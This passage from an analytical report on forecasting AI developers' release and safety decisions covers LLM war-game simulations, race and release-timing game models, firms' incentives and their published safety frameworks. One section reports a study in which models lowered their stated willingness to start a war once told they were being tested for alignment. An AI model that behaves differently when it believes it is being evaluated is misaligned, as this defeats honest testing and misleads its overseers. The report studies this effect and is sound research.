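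But models can also be very aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. People also behave differently near a deadline, so the change isn't necessarily an error. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

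Later in 2026, League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). They expected escalation because of Payne's results and earlier research, but both states avoided war. League and Dawson say nobody knows what causes the escalation in other studies.

Very small changes in the prompt may be one cause of such differences. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given its likely costs and chance of success. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The models' apparent priorities also shifted from the chance of success, which had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, to civilian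 casualties, which had the largest effect on 12 models' answers with it.

This problem especially affects forecasts about AI developers, because a scenario in which a company is tempted to skip safety tests resembles an alignment test even if the prompt doesn't call it one. If models respond to the resemblance, they may portray the company as more careful than it really is.

Running more sessions with the same model won't solve these problems, because they would measure that model's habits more precisely without supplying the variety found among people. In *Not Yet* (2026), people and language models competed at Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources among several contests. In one tournament, 89 percent of the models' allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2, while people's allocations were more varied and won more often.

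### Newer models and tested prompts

Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, and they were probably right. Payne's models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and whether they were bluffing. But the second-round results in Solopova's study suggest that a convincing discussion can still end in a decision that real people wouldn't make.

Better prompts are more promising. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which people have $20 and decide how much to give someone else. If most people offer between $6 and $9, a researcher can match the data by telling a model to pick a random number in that range. The same prompt makes no sense when people have only $5. A prompt such as "you are self-interested but fair" might work in both cases.

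Manning and Horton started with prompts based on a theory of behaviour, chose the mixture of prompts that best matched people's choices in one game, and tested it against people's choices in other games. Their main example used prompts based on level-k reasoning. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version of a game but failed on others.

They then drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the prompted model assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as equilibrium did. It assigned them 1.48 times as much as cognitive hierarchy, a relative of level-k, and 1.54 times as much as the same model without the special prompts. The model was GPT-4o, one of the models that Lamparth and colleagues had found unlike the experts, so the improvement came from the prompts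 rather than from a newer model.

Researchers could apply the same approach to the AI race by choosing prompts that match people's play at 10 and 60 percent risk, checking them on the 90 percent group, and then predicting a race that nobody has played. Success would show that the prompts can predict how strangers play for £2. To predict what OpenAI would do, the prompts would also have to work on real company decisions. Manning and Horton note that a strict test needs data that played no part in building the model. A model's training data may already cover past launches, so the test cases would have to be decisions that companies made after its training ended.

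Until someone runs that test, language models are more useful for preparing a role-play than for replacing the players. An organiser could run a scenario 50 times overnight with several models and two or three wordings. If a small change in wording reverses the result, the scenario may need rewriting before anyone pays for ten groups of people to play it.

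## Firms with different incentives

Most of the models and experiments so far give every player the same payoffs, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ in who controls them, how they earn money and their stated purpose. A forecaster has to work out which of these differences could change a decision and include those in a payoff table or role description.

### How the developers differ in late 2026

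Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The company must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. On other shareholder matters, the seven founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the voting power.

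Legal form alone doesn't separate Anthropic from its rivals. OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in 2025, under a nonprofit foundation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) presents Anthropic's legal duty as more significant than that foundation, and suggests that the duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. If so, a company's aims can raise its cost of capital. Google needs outside investors less because its parent, Alphabet, can pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

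*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can absorb some lost sales during a delay, but it has to keep growing to pay for that computing power.

Developers also differ in whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps the weights private. A company that publishes weights can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it earns less from being first because other companies can run the same model.

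These facts describe resources and, less reliably, aims. Beliefs about risk are harder to find in company documents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Mowshowitz thought the warning was brief and that the filing downplayed the danger. A list of risk factors also doesn't include probabilities, and a model requires one as an input.

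### One cautious firm in the release game

Suppose developer A loses 2 whenever it releases an undertested model, while B's payoffs stay as they were in the original release game.

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

Regardless of what the other firm does, A now does better by testing and B still does better by releasing. The only equilibrium is for A to test and B to release. A's caution leaves it worse off than B and raises B's payoff to 4, from the 1 B would get if both released.

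If A loses only 1 by releasing early, it gets 3 when B tests and 0 when B releases, whatever A itself does. A is then indifferent, and the model gives no forecast of its choice. A releases if the loss is any smaller and tests if it is any larger. The forecast therefore depends on the size of a loss that nobody outside the company can observe, and that A's own executives may not know until they have to choose.

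A forecaster can express this uncertainty as a probability. If the loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, three quarters of that range is above 1, so the chance that A tests is 75 percent. Past decisions can narrow the range. If A once gave up a launch that was worth about 1.5 to it, its loss from releasing that model was probably at least 1.5.

The same loss of 2 can have different causes. A might believe there is a 20 percent chance of an accident that would lower its payoff by 10. A safety evaluation that halved this estimate would then halve the loss and leave A indifferent. If A's leaders instead refuse on principle to skip tests, the evaluation would change nothing. Or A might be short of money and unable to survive a scandal, in which case a successful share sale would make it more willing to take risks. A would behave the same way in all three cases until the evaluation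 or the share sale, which is when someone would want a forecast.

Whether A's caution spreads to B depends on B's payoffs. In the version of the game with a race to the top, if B knows that A will test, B gets 3 by testing and only 2 by releasing early, so it tests too. "Both release" is then no longer an equilibrium, even though only A has unusual aims. If B is unsure whether A will test, it should test only if it thinks the chance that A will is above one half. Anthropic's charter and trust may therefore matter partly because they give rivals evidence that Anthropic will be cautious, regardless of how they affect Anthropic's own decisions.

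### Whose enmity determines safety

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* and mentioned unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. When everyone's capability is public, it is the follower who decides whether overtaking is worthwhile, so the follower's own enmity, *f*, replaces the common *e* in the earlier calculation. If the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower overtakes when

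*s* − *D* > (1 − *f*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*f*.

The leader can choose a safety level of *D*/*f* without being overtaken, where *D* is its lead and *f* is the follower's enmity. The leader's own enmity doesn't appear in the formula because, however friendly it feels towards the follower, it would rather win at that safety level than lose to a less careful follower. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 if the follower's enmity is 1, and 0.6 if it is 0.5.

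This result implies that a race can be safer when the more hostile company leads. Suppose one company thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) and the other thinks it would be half as bad (an enmity of 0.5). If the less hostile company leads by 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the more hostile company has the same lead, the chance is 40 percent, because the company behind it has less reason to take risks. A regulator who helped the less hostile company get ahead would make this race more dangerous.

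With more than two firms, a more distant follower can limit the leader's safety more than the closest one does. Suppose the runner-up is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a third firm is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The runner-up would allow the leader a safety level of 0.6, but the third firm would allow only 0.4. A forecaster who studied only the two front-runners would overestimate the leader's safety.

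Since the follower's feelings matter so much, the leader might try to change them. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues propose takes effect only once every competitor has signed, but the leader could also make a promise on its own. Suppose its lead is 0.3, the follower's enmity is 1, and the leader promises to donate half the prize to causes that both firms value at 60 percent as much as keeping the money. The follower then gets 0.3*s* if the leader wins, instead of nothing. The leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to about 0.43, and its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.34 even after the donation. If both firms signed the clause, the leader's safety would rise to 0.48.

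The leader's own enmity matters again if the leader can commit to a safety level before the follower chooses. Suppose the lead is 0.3, the follower's enmity is 1, and the leader doesn't care who wins. If the leader publicly commits to complete safety, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.7. That outcome is worth about 0.7 to the leader, compared with 0.3 if the leader won the race. With the same lead, any leader with an enmity below about 0.57 would do better to let the follower win in this way. A developer that cared mainly about a safe outcome might therefore let a hostile rival win, provided the rival would use the extra time to be more careful.

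### A firm that believes itself safer

Many developers would reject that last condition because they think their rivals are careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". Once a firm thinks its own technology is safer, the size of a shared catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a bigger catastrophe gives the firm a stronger reason to deploy first.

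Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, worth *V*, and deploying costs *I*. A catastrophe costs each firm *C*, whoever causes it. (The paper uses *D* for this loss.) A firm thinks its own AI has a probability *p* of being safe and its rival's a probability *q*. Deploying first is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I*, and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − *q*)*C*. The firm deploys when the first is larger, which means when

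*V* > (*I* − *C*(*p* − *q*))/*p*.

The table uses invented numbers, with a deployment cost of 10 and an 80 percent chance that the firm's own AI is safe.

| Chance that the rival's AI is safe, in the firm's opinion | Smallest prize worth deploying for, catastrophe costs 40 | Smallest prize worth deploying for, catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15 | 18.75 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 75% | 10 | 6.25 |
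| 70% | 7.5 | 0 |

Suppose a firm puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and thinks its rival is 5 points less safe. For a prize of 10, it expects to lose 22 by deploying and 25 by waiting, so it deploys. If it ignored its rival, it would deploy only for a prize of at least 37.5. If it thought its rival was 10 points less safe, it would deploy even for no prize. The firm that fears catastrophe most is therefore the most eager to deploy first if it trusts itself more than its rival, but the same fear makes it wait if it trusts its rival more.

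A firm with this belief may be right. If it is 5 points safer and the rival is about to deploy anyway, going first reduces the danger from 25 percent to 20. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right. Going first also usually means deploying earlier. In the paper's model, the chance of a safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research, with diminishing returns. If four years of research give an 80 percent chance, two years give about 55 percent. If a rival would deploy after four years with a 75 percent chance of a safe AI, a firm that deployed after two years to prevent this would raise the danger from 25 percent to 45.

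*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as examples of this reasoning. They are weak evidence of motive, because an executive who was racing for money would have every reason to make the same argument. Their later behaviour would be more informative. If outside evaluators found that a rival's models were at least as safe as its own, a company that raced out of concern should become more willing to wait, while one that raced for profit would have no new reason to. (A forecaster also has to allow for rivals who would never stop, since a company that believes in its own safety may act like one.)

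### Firms with more rivals than others

Google competes in search, phones, office software and cloud computing as well as AI models, while a start-up may have only a few direct competitors. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) adds differences in the number of competitors to Han and colleagues' race model. It places up to about 1,000 developers on a network in which each one races only against its neighbours. Each developer follows one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe, adds up its payoffs from all its races, and tends to copy the strategy of a neighbour that has earned more.

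When every developer had the same number of rivals, as on a grid, the results were almost the same as when everyone raced against everyone. When a few developers had many rivals and most had few, unsafe work became much rarer in short races for a large prize. This reduction was greatest in networks where a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other.

The payoffs from the earlier example suggest why. At a 60 percent risk of a setback, an unsafe developer earns 61 a round against a safe rival, and two safe developers earn 51 each. An unsafe developer with 20 safe neighbours therefore earns 1,220 in total, so its neighbours copy it. Once they have all done so, it earns only 30.8 from each race and its total falls to 616. A safe developer whose 20 neighbours copy it earns 1,020 and keeps earning it. A well-connected developer therefore earns more in the long run by being safe,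 because its neighbours copy what it does.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced some of the best-connected developers to always act safely. In short races, a small number of these developers led many others to act safely too. In races lasting a million rounds, forcing only the best-connected developer to act safely was usually enough to make the whole population safe. But when risk was low, this also suppressed the risk-taking that benefits developers in such long races. Uneven networks themselves also sometimes increased unsafe work in long races, at risks high enough for safety to be better for everyone.

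The evidence that a regulator only has to persuade Google is weak. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of an uneven network nearly vanished. The benefit therefore depends on smaller developers copying a big one because its total earnings are high, even if it does no better in each contest. The few frontier developers also nearly all compete with each other, which is closer to the case where the network made no difference.

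A more basic problem is that developers in this model copy their neighbours, while those in the release game calculate their best move. A company that always tests leads its neighbours towards safety in the network model, but in the original release game it leaves the market to a rival that releases early. To predict how one cautious company will affect the industry, a forecaster first has to decide whether the others will imitate it or take its customers.

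### Giving different companies to role-players

Role-play can represent these differences without assigning a number to each one. The organiser can describe them in the role sheets, choose players who resemble the real people, and divide a company's team into factions. An Anthropic team might include a founder, a director elected by the trust, a head of safety and someone responsible for paying for computing power. An Alphabet team might include an executive whose main concern is advertising.

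The sheet should give facts and let the player work out the character. For example, it could include "The trust elects most of your board, and you have committed to buy $800 billion of computing power" but not "You are deeply worried about AI", which tells the player how to decide. An organiser could check for stereotypes by giving half the groups the same facts under the other company's name. If groups delay more often when the company is called Anthropic, the difference comes from the company's reputation.

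Testing whether a single difference between firms matters takes many role-play sessions. Suppose seven of ten groups delay when the sheet mentions the trust, and four of ten when it doesn't. If the trust had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur more than a third of the time. The organiser would need about 40 groups for each version to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 70 and 40 percent. In an equilibrium model, an analyst can change a payoff in seconds, but doesn't know whether the new number is more accurate.

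Research gives only partial guidance on how to write and cast such roles. J. Scott Armstrong's view that casting need not be strict rests on little evidence, and RAND's China simulations suggest otherwise. Studies of personas for language models also have conflicting results.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also saw players' backgrounds affect the game. People with technical training often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a player's personal views or a cynical attempt to gain influence. A real company might act from either motive, but a forecaster needs to know whether the safety talk came from the role or the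 person playing it. These observations are the facilitators' impressions, and nobody measured them.

Players also portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government, especially near the end of the game, though this may show only what players expected of companies. The designers built the game around large firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, and later acknowledged that start-ups were producing the best AI systems. They had chosen Microsoft mainly for its investment in OpenAI, but a team playing Microsoft has to consider its shareholders and established software business, so its decisions are a poor guide to how OpenAI would behave.

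Beliefs are especially hard to assign to a player. Participants often objected when one company in the game became rich enough to "capture the future". Most equilibrium models in this field assume roughly that kind of prize, and some executives may believe in one. An analyst can enter a prize of 10,000 in a model whether or not it seems plausible, but a player who finds the idea absurd will probably not race for it convincingly, even if the belief is written on their role sheet.

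### Unstated aims, internal disputes and pressure

Companies don't always state their aims, and they write their documents for particular readers. In October 2026 Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that the company would not pace its development alone, and also that it was playing down its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. A month later Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. An analyst who had taken the filing at face value would have underestimated Anthropic's loss from rushing, though perhaps not by much, since the delay was only six weeks.

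Role-play can uncover an unstated aim if the aim is an ordinary human one. That may be why role-players did better than game theorists in Green's telephone takeover case, where the managers stood to lose their independence. Players naturally want to stay in charge, but it doesn't come naturally to them to want to build a dangerous technology because someone worse might build it first. For aims like that, a company's past decisions are probably a better guide than a role-player's intuition.

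Role-play has a clearer advantage for disagreements inside a company. An equilibrium model can include factions, but the analyst has to know how they reach a decision. If three directors put the loss from an early release at 0.2, 0.8 and 4, the average is about 1.7, and a model that treats the company as a single party predicts more testing. In a majority vote, however, two of the three would choose release. Even a model of the vote would leave out the effect of discussion among the directors. The Panalba boards, for example, rejected a withdrawal that many people voting alone had favoured.

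Some of these arguments arose unscripted in Intelligence Rising. When the American government team asked a technology company to develop autonomous weapons, the company's players debated the request and sometimes refused. But each company usually had only two or three players, too few to represent a board, a safety team and investors. The organiser also has to match the real company's voting rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so a session that gave the trust the final say could reach a decision that the real company would reverse.

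Neither method deals well with aims that change under pressure. Formal statements of purpose may hardly change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions promised the long-term benefit of humanity. That revision wouldn't help a forecaster predict a release date. Personal attitudes may not be a much better guide. They didn't predict unsafe choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, so a forecaster who carefully describes an executive's temperament might be describing the wrong thing.

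A model can account for competitive pressure if the analyst writes down beforehand how payoffs will change. Suppose A loses 2 by releasing an undertested model when it is level with B, and the loss shrinks by 0.5 for every month that A falls behind. A then tests if it is no more than two months behind, and releases early if the gap is larger. This forecast is useful because it can be tested, but the 0.5 is still a guess.

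Players change their minds during a session, but not necessarily for the reasons a company would. They get tired, want to finish, or slip back into their own opinions. The organiser can check whether players have slipped back into their own opinions by asking each one privately, before and after the session, what they would do themselves and what the person they are playing would do. If the two answers are closer after the session, the player has probably stopped playing the role.

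## Responses to rival releases

When a rival launches a model, a developer still testing its own wants to know how much business it will lose by waiting. No developer has published that figure, but sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from nearly every developer, give a rough idea. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked 358 models from 41 developers there weekly from February 2024 to October 2026.

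### What a rival's release costs

Zhang and colleagues count a model as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability at release. Buyers take about a month to adopt such a model. Its share of the marketplace's revenue then typically halves within twelve weeks, and about 4 percent of that share remains a year later. The model stays the same during this time, and its price rarely changes. Newer models from other developers take about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how the calculation treats customers who stay loyal to one developer.

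How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on what buyers use it for. Its share halves in nine weeks in programming, which makes up half of the traffic, and in nineteen weeks in finance. In translation, its share does not measurably decline.

The effect of any single release on an existing model's share is much harder to estimate. The share typically falls by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a rival releases a comparable model, but it also falls by about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without such a release. Comparable models arrive more than once every two weeks, so buyers are almost always still moving to earlier arrivals. Attributing the whole 23 percent to the latest release would therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

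OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data, and so are the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly. The figure of four fifths comes from only 28 models that were still on sale after a year, and its 95 percent interval runs from 63 to 112 percent. (It can exceed 100 because a model may gain customers for other reasons while it loses them to rivals.)

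A model can also lose market share without losing much income. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than after its first month. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median model's income would have fallen by between 67 and 78 percent.

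For a developer considering a delay, the most useful estimate is how much market share the whole company would lose. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a developer with 27 percent of the market that stopped releasing models would lose about 4 percent of its share each week, or about a fifth over six weeks, if buyers switched at once. Because buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of the adjustment, the share would be only about 8 percent lower after six weeks, and it would gradually recover if the developer then caught up. That loss matters to a company with huge computing bills, but it is far smaller than the loss in a winner-take-all race.

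### A game of release dates

Zhang and colleagues used their estimates to build a release game whose payoffs come from observed demand. Two equal developers compete while AI research advances at a steady pace. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model based on the latest research or keeps selling its old one. Its income depends on its market share, which depends on how far each developer's model is behind the latest research.

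A release attracts more customers when the rival's model is old. In a market where three equal developers have 27 percent each, one that gets about three and a half months of progress ahead of the others raises its share to 46 percent, and one that falls equally far behind drops to 14 percent. Because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, the two developers in the game don't want to stay level, and they take turns in the lead.

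| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer per year | Months between a rival's release and one's own | Releases per year if the two maximised joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6–0.8% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1–3% | no prediction | no prediction | 1.5–2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 1.1 |

At costs between 1 and 3 percent, each developer's best response keeps changing as the other's changes, so the calculation never settles. This is a problem because Zhang and colleagues estimate that the real cost is between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent. The last column shows that competing developers release more often than would be best for them jointly, especially when releases cost little. The game doesn't include accidents, so it can't show whether the extra releases are dangerous.

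At the lower costs, the game predicts four to six releases a year, about as many as the leading developers made. This is weak support, since other plausible costs would have given one or two. The gap between releases is a better test, and the game does badly on it. Anthropic had the largest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026, and it released 8 of the 30 frontier models from that period. Its median release came one week after a rival's frontier release, rather than the one or two months the game predicts.

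Developers in the game move once a month, so they can't release a week apart, which explains some of the mismatch. It doesn't explain all of it, because two releases a week apart would usually fall in the same month, and in the game's equilibrium no two releases do.

The gap expected by chance also depends on how often rivals release models. Anthropic's competitors released 22 frontier models in those 116 weeks, about one every five weeks. If every developer had picked dates at random, the latest rival release would typically have been three or four weeks old when Anthropic launched. The observed gap of one week is shorter, but with only eight launches the difference could be luck.

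If the pattern is real, Anthropic may sometimes have had a finished model ready and launched it when a rival moved. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so only the launch date could have been a response. Alternatively, developers may release at similar times because they get new chips at the same time or want to launch before the same holidays. Only the first explanation gives a forecaster reason to expect that a delay by one developer would slow the others. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence beyond launch dates, such as internal schedules written before the rival's announcement.

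### Hurrying or waiting

A rival's release can also give a developer a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release in the first of two periods, or test privately and decide in the second whether to release. An early release reveals whether the model is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the model. If only one firm releases early and its model is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

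In an example with invented numbers, a safe model earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs that firm 5. Each model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, so an early release loses 0.2 on average in the first period. Private testing catches every unsafe model, and the chance that both models are safe is 72 percent. If only one firm releases early, it keeps 70 percent of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these payoffs over the two periods.

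| Payoff to the firm in the row | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits and tests** | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| **Releases early** | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Both firms do best if both wait. But a firm that expects its rival to release early does better by releasing early too, partly because two early firms share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to the fear of missing out. Whatever the rival does, a firm's best response becomes releasing early if the firm that goes first keeps 80 percent of the market, and waiting if it keeps only 60 percent.

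When testing is poor and the two models share the same flaws, a firm may also wait because its rival's launch will reveal whether its own model is safe. Suppose that private tests catch only half of unsafe models, that the models are either both safe or both unsafe, and that the first firm to release keeps 60 percent. If its rival releases now, a firm gets 0.32 by waiting and 0.30 by releasing. If the rival waits, the firm gets 0.28 by releasing and about 0.03 by waiting. One firm therefore releases first and the other waits.

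A forecaster needs to know how much of the market an early firm keeps, and how much its launch reveals about other models, to predict whether a rival's launch will speed a developer up or slow it down. On OpenRouter, buyers switch to newer models so quickly that the advantage of launching first seems small. The advantage is probably larger when the buyers are companies that have built a model into their own systems. Zhang and colleagues also found that the extra revenue a developer earned after a big jump in capability did not measurably decline over a year if the developer kept releasing models, but this estimate is very imprecise.

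It is less clear how much one launch reveals about another company's model. Developers use similar methods, so a fault in one model may well be present in others, but a few weeks without incident after one launch don't prove that a rival's model is safe. Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing a model stops the harm, which wouldn't be true if its weights had been stolen or published.

### What developers say they will do

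The large developers have written some of their responses to rivals into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

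Google DeepMind has argued more broadly that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant developer applies them, and that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This wording may change, as the company has published four versions of its framework since May 2024.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this pledge with a weaker one in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone and that governments had been slow to act. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments …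 if competitors are blazing ahead".

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help speed up AI progress dramatically.

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it commits to do |
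|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that one has a better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

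Anthropic's stated best response to a careful rival is to be careful too, but it does not promise in the appendix to delay when a close rival is careless. If every developer adopted such a rule, it could be an equilibrium for all of them to be careful, but also for all of them to be careless.

Anthropic's original pledge was closer to a promise always to test. In the original version of the release game, such a promise lets a rival take the market, but if there is a race to the top, it encourages the rival to test too. Anthropic's explanation for changing the pledge implies that it now fears something closer to the original version of the game, although it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

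The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead fits Fudenberg and Koh's model with temporary pauses less well than it fits *Racing to the Precipice*, where a large lead makes the leader more careful. Anthropic's behaviour probably won't settle which model is right, because if American developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

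Stated responses have been a poor guide to conduct so far. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. If the reports were right, a forecaster who watched only for a public change in OpenAI's requirements would have missed the reduction in testing time. In September 2026, however, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals were close. The framework's clause on rival releases is compatible with both decisions because it states only what OpenAI may do.

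Anthropic's conduct has also differed from its conditions. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse without waiting for other companies, and it says some of them later adopted similar filters. Its November 2026 delay didn't depend on its rivals either. The policy allows this, since Anthropic says there that it would also strongly consider pausing in situations its three commitments don't cover.

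A developer can also rewrite its rules when they become hard to follow. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the February version broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Rivals may have been among those people, and they now have less reason to believe the next promise. A forecaster should therefore treat the clauses as evidence of what a company has thought about, and give more weight to what it did the last time a careful choice required a sacrifice.

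### Averages and single decisions

Equilibrium models are suited to questions about patterns across many releases. In Zhang and colleagues' game, developers release less often when each release costs more. An analyst could therefore predict that a large rise in the cost of testing will lead to fewer launches, then check the prediction by counting launches over the following two years. The game can't be used to predict whether Google will bring forward a particular launch after a particular announcement by OpenAI. Developers in the game know exactly how old each other's models are, and are never delayed by a safety team's concerns or an unfinished product.

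The baseline for any single response is how often developers make that move anyway. A developer with four frontier releases a year has a little over a one in four chance of making one in any four-week period. The baseline for price cuts is much lower. The list price of a model with unpublished weights changed in about 5 percent of months on OpenRouter, and for heavily used models, rises were as common as cuts. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models in January 2025 at roughly a tenth of its competitors' prices, the prices of existing models barely moved. Developers usually compete on price by releasing a better or cheaper model. If half the groups in a role-play answered a rival by cutting the price of an old model, the organiser should suspect that the players assumed AI developers compete on price the way supermarkets do.

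Role-play is more useful than an equilibrium model for choices that depend on the particular people making them. A company whose tests have found something worrying might launch anyway, wait to see how the rival's model fares, or offer its own only to vetted customers. It might also publish the weights of an older model to hurt the new leader. A demand model can estimate the damage from that last move. Suppose every developer that keeps its weights private stopped improving its models. If open-weight models held 19 percent of the market, each of those developers would lose share at a rate of about 41 percent a year. If open-weight models held 39 percent, the rate would be about 66 percent. But the demand model can't predict whether Meta's executives would accept the criticism for publishing the weights, while players arguing as those executives at least have to consider it.

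Role sheets should include the figures on lost customers, since players told only that "the market is slipping away" will probably rush. They should not suggest that a company behind in the race is bound to cut corners, because people who were behind in the laboratory race did so only slightly more often, if at all. The players also need to know whether their own model is ready, which outsiders usually can't find out, so an organiser can run ten sessions with a finished model and ten with one that needs six more weeks of testing. If eight groups launch within a month in the first set and two in the second, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the real model is finished, the forecast chance of a launch within a month is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20, or 38 percent. A leaked test result or a job advert for launch staff would change the 30 percent, and the forecaster could update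 the forecast without rerunning the sessions.

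## Responses to regulation and to calls to slow down

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI developers responded to a European code of practice, a rival's call for a slower pace, a White House accord and a rival's decision to postpone a training run. Nobody seems to have published a role-play or equilibrium-model forecast of these responses beforehand. The race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, and the Intelligence Rising games, predate all four episodes, but they describe general patterns, and working out what they implied for a particular case takes some judgement. Li Gan's model, from November 2026, came after the accord but includes a prediction of the accord's effects.

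### A voluntary code in Europe

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to comply with the EU's AI Act and find another way to prove it. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's list of signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the other requirements harmful to innovation.

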